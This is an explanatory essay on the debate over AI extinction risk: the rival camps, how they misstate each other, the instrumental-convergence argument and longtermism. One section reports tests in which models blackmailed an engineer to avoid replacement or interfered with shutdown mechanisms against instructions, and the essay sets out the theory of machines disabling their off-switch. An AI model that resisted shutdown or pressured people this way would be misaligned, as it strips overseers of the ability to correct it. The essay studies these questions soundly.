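# How the camps in the AI extinction-risk debate misdescribe each other

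## The dispute over AI extinction risk and who takes part in it

People who build, study and write about artificial intelligence disagree about whether it could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. The worry is decades old, but the public argument dates mostly from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and it intensified again in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the latest round to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left the AI company Anthropic and said that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down.

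In much of this debate, people attack positions that their opponents say they have never held. The opponents object, and later exchanges go much the same way.

### An exchange in which both sides objected

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. It argues that AI, like electricity and the internet, is transformative but still a tool that people and institutions can absorb and steer. Two weeks earlier, a group including the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Readers soon treated the two as opposite ends of the debate.

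The AI 2027 team replied that summer in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They wrote that the public saw them as the people who think AI will be fast and Narayanan and Kapoor as the people who think it will be slow, and that this was "not quite that simple" but pretty close. They objected to the contrast Narayanan and Kapoor had drawn between AI gradually taking over AI research and "a singular, discontinuous moment" when machines begin to improve themselves. The AI 2027 team answered that their model has no such moment, only continuous curves that become very steep.

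Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, complained in turn that the reply "mostly talks past us". For example, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. The AI 2027 team replied that life on the savanna put no special pressure on people to be perfect forecasters, so there was no reason to expect the ceiling to be at the human level. But Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay has a section denying that biology sets the limits of human ability, arguing that people owe their abilities largely to their tools, including AI. The AI 2027 reply also described how better methods had improved human forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled that anyone would offer this as a refutation, since they thought it was their own point. They also asked readers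 not to mistake them for "AI skeptics".

Neither side argued in bad faith, and each thanked the other for engaging. They misread each other, but they also disagree on substance. The AI 2027 team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thinks the result will be capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles skeptics cite. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of those obstacles lie outside the AI systems, in laws, organizations and habits, so no improvement in technical design will remove them.

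### The question and its vocabulary

Veiga (2026) writes in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that the dispute is about whether advanced AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival, and whether the companies developing it are doing enough to prevent that. Someone can agree that AI could pose this threat and still disagree with every proposed remedy.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Participants in the debate often use the term more loosely, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds examples on both sides. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known people warning about extinction, has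 used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. The paper proposes reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. That would be clearer, but it would exclude a future in which people survive with no say over anything, which many people worried about existential risk consider nearly as bad as extinction.

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the idea incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The AI 2027 team replies that a jumbo jet is still larger than a person, even though "size" is also a vague notion.

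Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that responsible people want them to pursue. Control means auditing, monitoring and restricting a system so that it does little damage whatever its goals are. Narayanan and Kapoor think control without alignment is achievable and not especially hard. The AI 2027 team thinks it works only while AI remains close to human level.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead capable agents to the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A machine trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess will both do worse if someone switches them off.

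A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe. These figures are hard to compare because people have different outcomes and deadlines in mind. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Someone else who says 10% may also be counting permanent loss of control, and may mean by the end of the century.

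### More than two sides

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, and many who work on AI policy attacked it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes two stereotypes that came out of the dispute. "Ethics" people supposedly care about bias, inequality and mistreated workers, see the problems as social, and think AI is overhyped. "Alignment" people supposedly care about extinction, see the problem as technical, and believe the hype. The piece rejects both stereotypes, since many people hold a mixture of these opinions and both groups think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. The groups differ most over how likely AI is to get out of control.

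That pair leaves out anyone who wants faster AI development. *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an AFP guide that the broadcaster eNCA ran, covers doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies, but leaves out the critics of AI's present harms. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the US radio network NPR, rejects the two-sided picture and describes a range of competing voices. Four groups are enough for most purposes, though some people belong to more than one.

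The concerned think that AI poses a substantial existential risk, mainly because developers may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. This group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. It also includes Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Opponents call them all "doomers", which hides differences such as that between Amodei, whose company builds the most advanced systems, and Yudkowsky, who wants everyone to stop building them. *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* uses "doomers" only for people who think catastrophe is almost certain, and has a separate camp of "worriers".

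Skeptics think the risk is very small, far off or too poorly supported to act on. Franzen, for example, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Narayanan and Kapoor are also skeptics in this sense, though they object to the label and are right that they don't doubt AI's importance. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they doubt that anyone can attach a meaningful probability to it. Someone can be skeptical about extinction and still expect enormous changes from AI, and a lot of confusion comes from using the same word for doubts about extinction and doubts about AI's importance.

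Present-harms critics are skeptics who argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, and the linguist Emily Bender are prominent examples. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, names data centers and AI weapons as the main things the public is overlooking.

Optimists expect advanced AI to be controllable and very beneficial. They include Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has long called their warnings overblown. That makes LeCun a skeptic too. Accelerationists are the optimists who want AI as fast as possible and oppose most restraint. The usual examples are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. Their moral argument, as Prospect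 summarizes it, is that AI will save lives, so we owe it to future generations to hurry. The AFP guide groups Huang and LeCun with the accelerationists, but the label doesn't quite fit Huang. He wants the industry to go as fast as it can "but not faster than we should", and he calls safety concerns legitimate.

Any yes-or-no question splits these people into two sides, but the sides change with the question. Gebru and Andreessen both say governments should not be worrying about extinction now, and Hinton disagrees. On whether AI companies need stricter rules, Gebru sides with Hinton against Andreessen. Hinton and Andreessen agree that AI will soon be powerful enough to remake the world. People can therefore share a side for rather different reasons, as LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell did at the 2023 Munk Debate on AI risk.

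These temporary alliances reduce accuracy because people present an answer to one critic as an answer to another. For example, critics who suspect that extinction warnings serve Silicon Valley have different theories of how. Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear to win strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with. *AI Doomer Doublethink* (2026), by a self-described skeptic who writes the newsletter Internet of Bugs, offers nearly the reverse theory, that fear of a foreign superintelligence lets American companies escape accountability. Evidence that Anthropic has proposed exemptions for small competitors would count against Sacks's theory but not against the other.

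### Straw men, weak men and unwelcome criticism

A straw man is a position that someone attributes to an opponent who does not hold it. The "discontinuous moment" was a straw man, at least as a description of the AI 2027 model. A weak man is a position that some opponents do hold, but that a critic presents as typical of them or as their strongest. It is harder to spot because some opponents do hold it. "Doomers think we are certainly going to die" is a weak man. A few people come close to saying it, so a critic can find a quotation, but the quotation is little evidence of what the others believe.

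Some criticism is fair even though its target dislikes it. The AI 2027 team reported that they could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline for transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that they offer no concrete scenarios for 2035 or 2045. They think such scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's assumptions. The description is accurate, so it would be a mistake to call it a straw man. The two sides disagree about whether it describes a fault.

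People who want to avoid these errors sometimes try to steelman, or construct the strongest version of an opposing argument. *AI Doomer Doublethink* makes a serious attempt. It promises a "best version" of the case for AI risk: developers grow AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can understand or predict them, so they will "necessarily" be misaligned, so they will necessarily come into conflict with humanity, and once they are superintelligent nobody will be able to stop them. This is, at best, the most pessimistic wing's version of the case. Someone whose p(doom) is 10% or 20% cannot accept it, because "necessarily" leaves no room for the 80% or 90% chance they give to avoiding doom.

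He goes on to argue that a worldwide ban on superintelligence would be impossible to verify, so the only remaining option is for the right people to build it first, and the doomers therefore end up working for the accelerationists. But the premise about verification is his own, and anyone who thinks inspectors could enforce a ban would not reach the conclusion he holds against them.

A stricter check is the ideological Turing test, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Someone states an opposing view, and judges try to tell whether the writer believes it. A steelman would fail this test if it made an excellent argument that no opponent has ever used. An answer that passes may include the other side's bad reasons, faithfully reproduced.

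### Three questions to ask of an attribution

Three questions help in judging a claim that a group believes X: has anyone in the group said it, is it typical of the group, and does the group's argument depend on it? If the argument does not depend on X, then X is a straw man when nobody in the group has said it and a weak man when only a few have. If the group's conclusion does not follow without X, the critic has found a real problem, even if most members deny X. Refuting a belief that the argument does not depend on does not weaken the group's case, even if nearly all members hold it.

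Commenting on the warnings of September 2026, Huang said that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" and that there was "a 0% chance" of it (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). His comment implies that the people giving the warnings expect the world to end by 2030.

The nearest statement to the prediction Huang rejects comes from a former Anthropic researcher, who said the systems the company was hurrying to develop "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). "Could" is much weaker than "will", so Huang's first sentence rebuts a prediction the researcher did not make. The two do disagree over his second sentence, because a chance of zero contradicts "could".

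The evidence cited here does not show that 2030 is the usual expectation, though ruling that out would take a survey that asked for dates. Hubinger's figure covers a decade, so it runs to 2036. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, but the question, as Alexander quotes it, set no date.

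The case for precautions does not depend on extinction happening by 2030. If there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction by 2036, that is a strong reason to take precautions now, even if 2030 passes safely. Huang would have to show that the chance is negligible over the longer period too. He may well believe that, but ruling out extinction by 2030 does not show it.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

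Published texts, recordings and transcripts are usually the quickest way to disprove a false attribution, but they don't help when the alleged statement was private. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the claim himself, as Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI recounts in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). Without a recording, the claim is hearsay and the denial can't be verified either. Three months later Amodei rejected another attribution, that he wants humanity to give up its free will to AI. He called it "absurd", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he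 wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). His denial is good evidence of what he will defend now, but checking whether he ever said anything close to it requires looking at his earlier statements.

The Grace survey is strong evidence against the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes extinction seriously. It measures views only among the people who answered, so it is much weaker evidence about activists or company executives, whom it did not sample. Changing the wording from "extinction" to "extinction or permanent disempowerment" can also change the result.

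Logic can show what an argument requires even when nobody in the debate has noticed. The AI 2027 scenario requires very fast growth in AI capabilities but not a sudden jump, so proof that there will be no jump would not refute it.

None of these reveals a motive directly. Huang said that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and then that he did not know what the reasons were. His inference works only if the warnings are senseless, which is the point in dispute. His own motives can be questioned just as easily, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Money does matter to some extent. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts it among the causes of the split between AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers, but calls it simplistic to treat it as the only one. The best available evidence about motive is indirect, such as whether people said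 the same things before they had anything to gain. Alexander argues that the heads of the AI companies did, in many cases before they worked in the industry. If he is right, profit does not explain well why they came to hold the view, though it might explain why some of them now express it so loudly.

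## Does the argument for AI risk need a robot uprising?

Critics often say that people worried about AI risk got their fears from science fiction. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists names people have called the worry, including "Terminator-like fantasies", "technopanic" and "Frankenstein complex". The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on machines waking up and rebelling. If it did, the criticism would be serious. But some people who make the argument have presented it in ways that make the criticism understandable.

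### The argument in four premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it. Combining the three gives roughly this:

1. Developers will build AI systems that are much better than people at planning and at getting results in the world.
2. At least some of these systems will pursue goals that differ from what people want.
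3. For most goals such a system could have, it will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goals and gains resources.
4. People will not correct the problem before the system is able to stop them from correcting it.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of their future to an AI system, and might not survive.

The premise about goals comes mostly from the difficulty of specifying what people want. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that there is very little chance of writing down human objectives completely and correctly, and that a highly competent machine pursuing an incomplete version is likely to do great harm. Bostrom (2012) adds in *The Superintelligent Will* the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, making a machine smarter won't by itself make its goals kinder. But the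 thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that harmful goals are likely.

Omohundro's example of instrumental convergence was a chess robot that resists being turned off so it can keep playing. He wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to his friends. Bostrom, more carefully, says that the reason to survive applies to agents whose goals extend into the future, and only "under a fairly wide range of conditions". A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as something with the same goals survives.

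The last premise is easiest to believe if AI improves itself very fast, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* includes this "intelligence explosion" as a separate step in its reconstruction of the argument. A slower route is also possible if people notice the problem but the system's owners profit too much from the system to turn it off.

None of the four premises involves malice, hatred, consciousness or a robot body. They do involve goals, but only in the sense that a heat-seeking missile has a goal. Yampolskiy's list of common objections includes the claims that AI can't be conscious and that it has no body to hurt people with. Proof that no machine will ever be conscious would not weaken the argument. The objection about bodies is slightly stronger, because a system has to affect the world somehow, but an internet connection and money to pay people might be enough.

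### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell's best-known illustration is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that death is bad for such a robot only because "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

Made-up numbers can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing else affects its score. There is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and it can disable the switch without otherwise affecting the delivery. Its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. A robot that always takes the action with the highest expected score will disable the switch, and it would do the same if the chance of someone pressing it were one in a million.

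Now suppose the designers subtract 0.1 for tampering with the switch. Disabling it then yields 0.9, which is less than 0.95, so the robot leaves it alone. This works for one robot with one switch, but the robot could also lock the door, distract the person near the switch or do something else with the same effect, and the designers need a big enough penalty for each.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a fix that doesn't need such a list. (Russell is one of the authors.) They gave the robot the task of maximizing value for a person without knowing exactly what that person values. The robot can carry out a plan directly, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the plan is worth U to the person, and π is the probability that she lets it go ahead given U, the robot's incentive to wait for her decision is

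Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value and switching off is worth 0. For example, say the robot gives a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting directly has an expected value of 2. If the person knows which it is and blocks the plan only when it is bad, waiting is worth 6. Δ is therefore 4, and the robot does best by leaving the switch in her hands.

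The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgment. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10 and expects her to block it by mistake one time in ten, waiting for her decision is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so it bypasses her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. But this behavior is worrying when the robot's certainty is mistaken.

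Russell believes that machines built to maximize a fixed objective will tend to resist people, not that every intelligent machine must. He proposes building a different kind. According to the paper, the incentive is "not caused by a built-in instinct".

### Early complaints about the retelling

People concerned about AI risk were complaining about the robot-uprising version of their argument well before ChatGPT. The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, helped organize an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, says that within a day the media had described it as "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising". He then lists eight views about AI that he considers ill-informed, but not all of them misread the argument. "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent" is true, but people offer it as an objection to an argument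 that doesn't assume malevolence. Some skeptics do believe "It's impossible" or "It won't happen in our lifetime", and they can reject the argument on those grounds without misreading it.

Tegmark's later list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, is clearer about this. He says that the typical article with a picture of an armed robot combines three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. If a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference whether the car is conscious. People don't generally hate ants, but they will flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam, and Tegmark worries that humans could end up in the ants' position. He locates the trouble in intelligence with the wrong goals, whether or not it has a robot body.

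One item on the list is out of date. The claim that people who worry about AI think superhuman AI is only a few years away is listed as a myth, because most of those on record guessed it would take at least decades. Many people who worry about AI, including the AI 2027 team, now do expect it within a few years, so a skeptic who says this about them today is correct.

LeCun disliked the pictures too. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* quotes him recalling that the illustration in press articles about AI used to be "always Terminator, 100 percent". He and Tegmark agreed that this image was nonsense but disagreed about whether there was a better argument behind it. The psychologist Steven Pinker thought there wasn't much of one. In *We’re told to fear robots*, a passage published by Popular Science, he attributed the "Robopocalypse" to a muddled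 idea of intelligence that owes more to "a Nietzschean will to power" than to science.

### LeCun and Zador's article

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same case at more length in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that people seem to worry most about "power-hungry robots deciding, of their own volition, to take over the world". They answered that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". People connect the two because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and reproduce. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

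The two sides agree on a surprising amount of this. LeCun and Zador say that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself, which is nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom also warns against expecting human drives in machines. But LeCun and Zador conclude that a machine without a survival instinct is unlikely to seek control, and the coffee robot is a counterexample to that reasoning. Their article doesn't mention the coffee robot or instrumental goals.

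They may be right about what worries the public, though they cite no survey. But the article attacks a straw man if it is meant as a reply to Omohundro, Bostrom or Russell. A few weeks later, Russell rejected the same story in The New York Times, writing that the problem is not a humanoid robot that "becomes conscious and decides to hate humans" (quoted in The Lowdown Blog, 2019).

### The exchange that followed

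LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the discussion underneath was better than the article. Someone later preserved the discussion as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

A commenter named Elliot Olds pointed out that the people most worried about AI think power and survival are useful for almost any goal, and said he had never seen LeCun address this. Russell then gave a harsher version of the coffee robot example, in which the robot can press a button that switches off the human who might switch it off. He stressed that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and claimed that nobody could answer the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

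When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun correctly restated the argument that a robot can't fetch coffee if it's dead, so it will develop self-preservation as a sub-goal. He knew the idea, unlike most AI experts. The EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* reports that only 21% of them are familiar with the term "instrumental convergence". But LeCun thought the argument mattered only in a "fantasy world" where people are clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them objectives with no safeguards.

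He gave five reasons. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its "self-preservation instinct" disappears and you can turn it off. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add more safeguards later. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack. And given similar computing power, a second machine built solely to neutralize a rogue one would always win, because specialized machines beat general ones.

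Most of these are real answers. The safeguards are reasons to doubt that the machine's goals will differ from ours, and the other measures are reasons to doubt that correction will come too late. The point about delivered coffee is weaker, since the robot is dangerous before the coffee arrives. Bostrom had also argued in 2012 that a machine with a limited goal may not stop once it has met it. A machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as the checking sacrificed nothing that mattered to the goal. LeCun's word "instinct" is wrong because the point of the example is that the robot has none.

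Zador had a different objection. He questioned whether disabling the human was the best solution, since an ordinary robot would risk retaliation and an all-powerful one could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that it is the best solution in the problem as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. The toy problem proves that dangerous behavior doesn't require a survival instinct. Zador was right that it can't prove violence would be the best choice for a real machine with thousands of other options. But his force field protects people from the robot's violence while leaving them unable to correct the robot.

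The clearest misstatement came next, when LeCun wrote that it was missing the point to argue that "emotions of survival etc will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior". Nobody had argued this, and Russell had just said that emotions had nothing to do with it. But LeCun also gave his best analogy in the same comment, writing that a car without brakes would certainly kill people and asking why anyone would build one.

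Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, also asked why people would build machines that don't share their values, though she granted that alignment is hard. Russell replied that they do it all the time, as when social media platforms choose posts to maximize clicks. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw an ordinary case of someone noticing a bad side effect and fixing it. I think both are right about Facebook, but the example is a poor guide to a system that could resist being fixed.

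LeCun also claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. Many people consider it an existential or near-existential threat, and he attributed it to companies pursuing profit.

Bengio tried to summarize the dispute. He wrote that it came down to whether people can handle misaligned objectives, and that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability that they can, while Russell was not. LeCun later listed points they might agree on. He wrote that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, must do so whenever bad effects appear, and should have an easy way to train small corrections. They still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective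 that nobody could modify. This describes the crux well, and it doesn't require a machine that lusts for power. Bengio's last comment was that the more powerful the system, the more damage a mistake does and the less warning people get.

LeCun also objected that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. Systems learned a task in advance and then carried it out, with no way to depart from it. Until someone had a design for an autonomous machine, he said, he and the others were "arguing about the sex of angels". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an ordinary chess program would defend itself, because such a program searches only over chess moves, which don't include protecting its power supply. It is much less reassuring about a system that can run commands on a computer and send emails.

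The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, thought the exchange might confuse newcomers. His concern was that nobody noticed they should have been debating how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for the objectives a machine might really have, or that training will teach it to seek power. Russell's proof about one toy problem doesn't show how likely this is, and neither does LeCun's remark that it would be stupid to build such a machine.

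### The concerned tell vivid stories too

Skeptics have a fair complaint here, because some of the human-like language came from people who warn about AI risk. Omohundro said in a 2008 presentation, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Russell describes his robot as "dead" when it is off, and in a remark LeCun quoted during the exchange, he said that if you threaten it on its way to the coffee, "it's going to kill you". In his list of myths, Tegmark recommends an e-book with a "Terminator" scenario that he describes as more plausible than the film.

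Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014) presented Omohundro's argument under a headline he did not write. But the piece quoted him saying that a robot might develop the subgoal of "permanently stopping the roboticist", so it is hard to blame the headline writer for calling this an uprising.

The reply is that "the robot wants to survive" is shorthand. One can replace it with "disabling the switch has a higher expected score than leaving it alone", and the argument still works. Bostrom saw the problem early and avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower has to resist. He remarked that nobody speaks of a human drive to fill out tax returns, though most people have good instrumental reasons to do it.

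I think the reply defends the argument successfully, but it is less successful in defending the wording, which also changes how certain the conclusion sounds. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The "unless" is important because LeCun's safeguards are meant to do that counteracting. A listener who remembers the sociopath and forgets the "unless" will think Omohundro predicted an inevitable rebellion. Omohundro recalls people at his lectures standing up, red in the face and screaming. Some of them had probably misunderstood him, which his wording made easy to do.

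### What tests of current models add

The 2019 exchange was about imaginary robots, but researchers have since tested real systems. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic placed it in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that in most runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had designed the scenario so that the model's only real options were blackmail or accepting its replacement.

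*Existential Indifference* (2026) summarizes other experiments, by the research group Palisade, that tested shutdown directly. In up to 97% of trials, models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, despite explicit instructions not to. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler test. Researchers asked a model whether to replace one piece of software with another, and told it sometimes that it was the current version and sometimes that it was the proposed replacement. If the model invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement, the inconsistency is evidence of a bias toward self-preservation.

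These results count against the idea that self-preserving behavior appears only if someone builds it in, since nobody at Anthropic set out to make a model that blackmails engineers. The results are much weaker evidence that the models reason as the coffee robot does.

Skeptics have several other explanations. One is that the instructions were ambiguous, and the model, told both to finish its work and to allow shutdown, wrongly put finishing its work first. This is less plausible, though still possible, when the model is explicitly told not to interfere. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests a small model's choices between staying on and stopping, warns that a preference for staying on does not demonstrate a motive or intention.

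The most thorough criticism comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares tests for AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimp that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimp and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including too many anecdotes, missing control conditions and unwarranted talk of what models "want" or "understand". They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously. The role-swapping test is the sort of control they ask for.

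Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". As The Next Web (2026) put it, "Claude did what the stories said it would do." If so, science-fiction films were a fairly good guide to the model's behavior, even though they were a poor guide to the argument for AI risk. This would be imitation rather than instrumental reasoning, so it would not confirm Omohundro's theory. It would still weaken LeCun and Zador's reassurance about evolution, because a machine that never evolved can apparently pick up survival behavior from human writing.

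Anthropic also says that later models never use blackmail in these tests, which supports LeCun's view that people can correct bad behavior when they find it. Silicon Canals, in an article corrected in October 2026, notes that the science fiction explanation is the researchers' preferred hypothesis, not a proven cause. It adds that some later models may have read descriptions of the test during training, and that a zero in one test can't show what a model would do in another setting.

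## Does concern about AI extinction depend on longtermist ethics?

The coffee robot example illustrates what a machine might do, but whether people should spend money to prevent it is an ethical question. Some critics think people worried about AI extinction can justify the spending only by counting enormous numbers of people who don't exist yet. These critics have in mind longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one. If the case for worrying about AI depended on strong longtermism, people who reject that view could reasonably ignore the case.

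Concern about extinction from AI does not depend on longtermist ethics, because the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough to justify it. But some conclusions that people draw about AI do depend on giving moral weight to future people, and critics who trace the concern to longtermism are partly right about its origins.

### The charge and the history behind it

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they see as a bundle of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarizes their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which traces the push for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American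 eugenics. The summary accuses the people behind that push of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

This charge is mainly against people who build AGI, but Gebru has extended it to people who warn about AGI. When Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in May 2023, she tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle and noted that he cited Nick Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023).

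The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) makes the ethical complaint more directly, writing that longtermists let concern for future people overshadow current moral problems. She calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of hazards that could kill huge numbers of people soon but would leave humanity able to flourish later.

One can argue for the charge more strongly than these quotations do. AI is certainly harming people now, while extinction is speculative, so extinction should come first only if it would be a vastly larger harm. It would be vastly larger only if one counts the trillions of people who would never be born. So anyone who puts extinction first must be counting them, perhaps without noticing.

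Much of the history fits. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, as Torres recalls in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. In 2003 Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because so many future lives are at stake. He later imagined a 1% chance of a future with 10^52 digital lives. In a passage that Torres quotes in Mindplex, an online magazine, he concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. (The figures as quoted actually give about 10^30 lives, ten billion times more than he claims. At this scale it hardly matters.)

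By 2022 some of the people warning about AI were paid with longtermist money. Effective altruists were funding work on AI and other dangers through the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund. The FTX Future Fund, which promised to improve "humanity's long-term prospects," closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that year.

But an idea can come from longtermists without depending on longtermist ethics. Bengio can accept Bostrom's account of why a machine might resist being switched off while rejecting his ethical views about unborn people. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. Applied to Bengio, it mostly reflects whom he has read.

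### The argument with and without future people

Suppose a policy costs C and lowers the probability of extinction by Δp. N people are alive now, and F more would live later if humanity survived. Let v be the value of saving a life, and let w be the weight a future life gets compared with a present one, from 0 to 1. The policy is worth its cost if

Δp × (N + wF) × v > C

A strong longtermist sets w at or near 1 and believes F is enormous, so almost any Δp is enough. Someone who gives no weight to future people sets w to 0, which leaves

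Δp > C / (N × v)

The strong version of the charge says this second condition can't be met. But with eight billion people alive today, lowering the risk by one in a thousand would save eight million of them on average. Whether a policy to do that is justified depends on what it costs and whether it works, not on the moral status of people not yet born.

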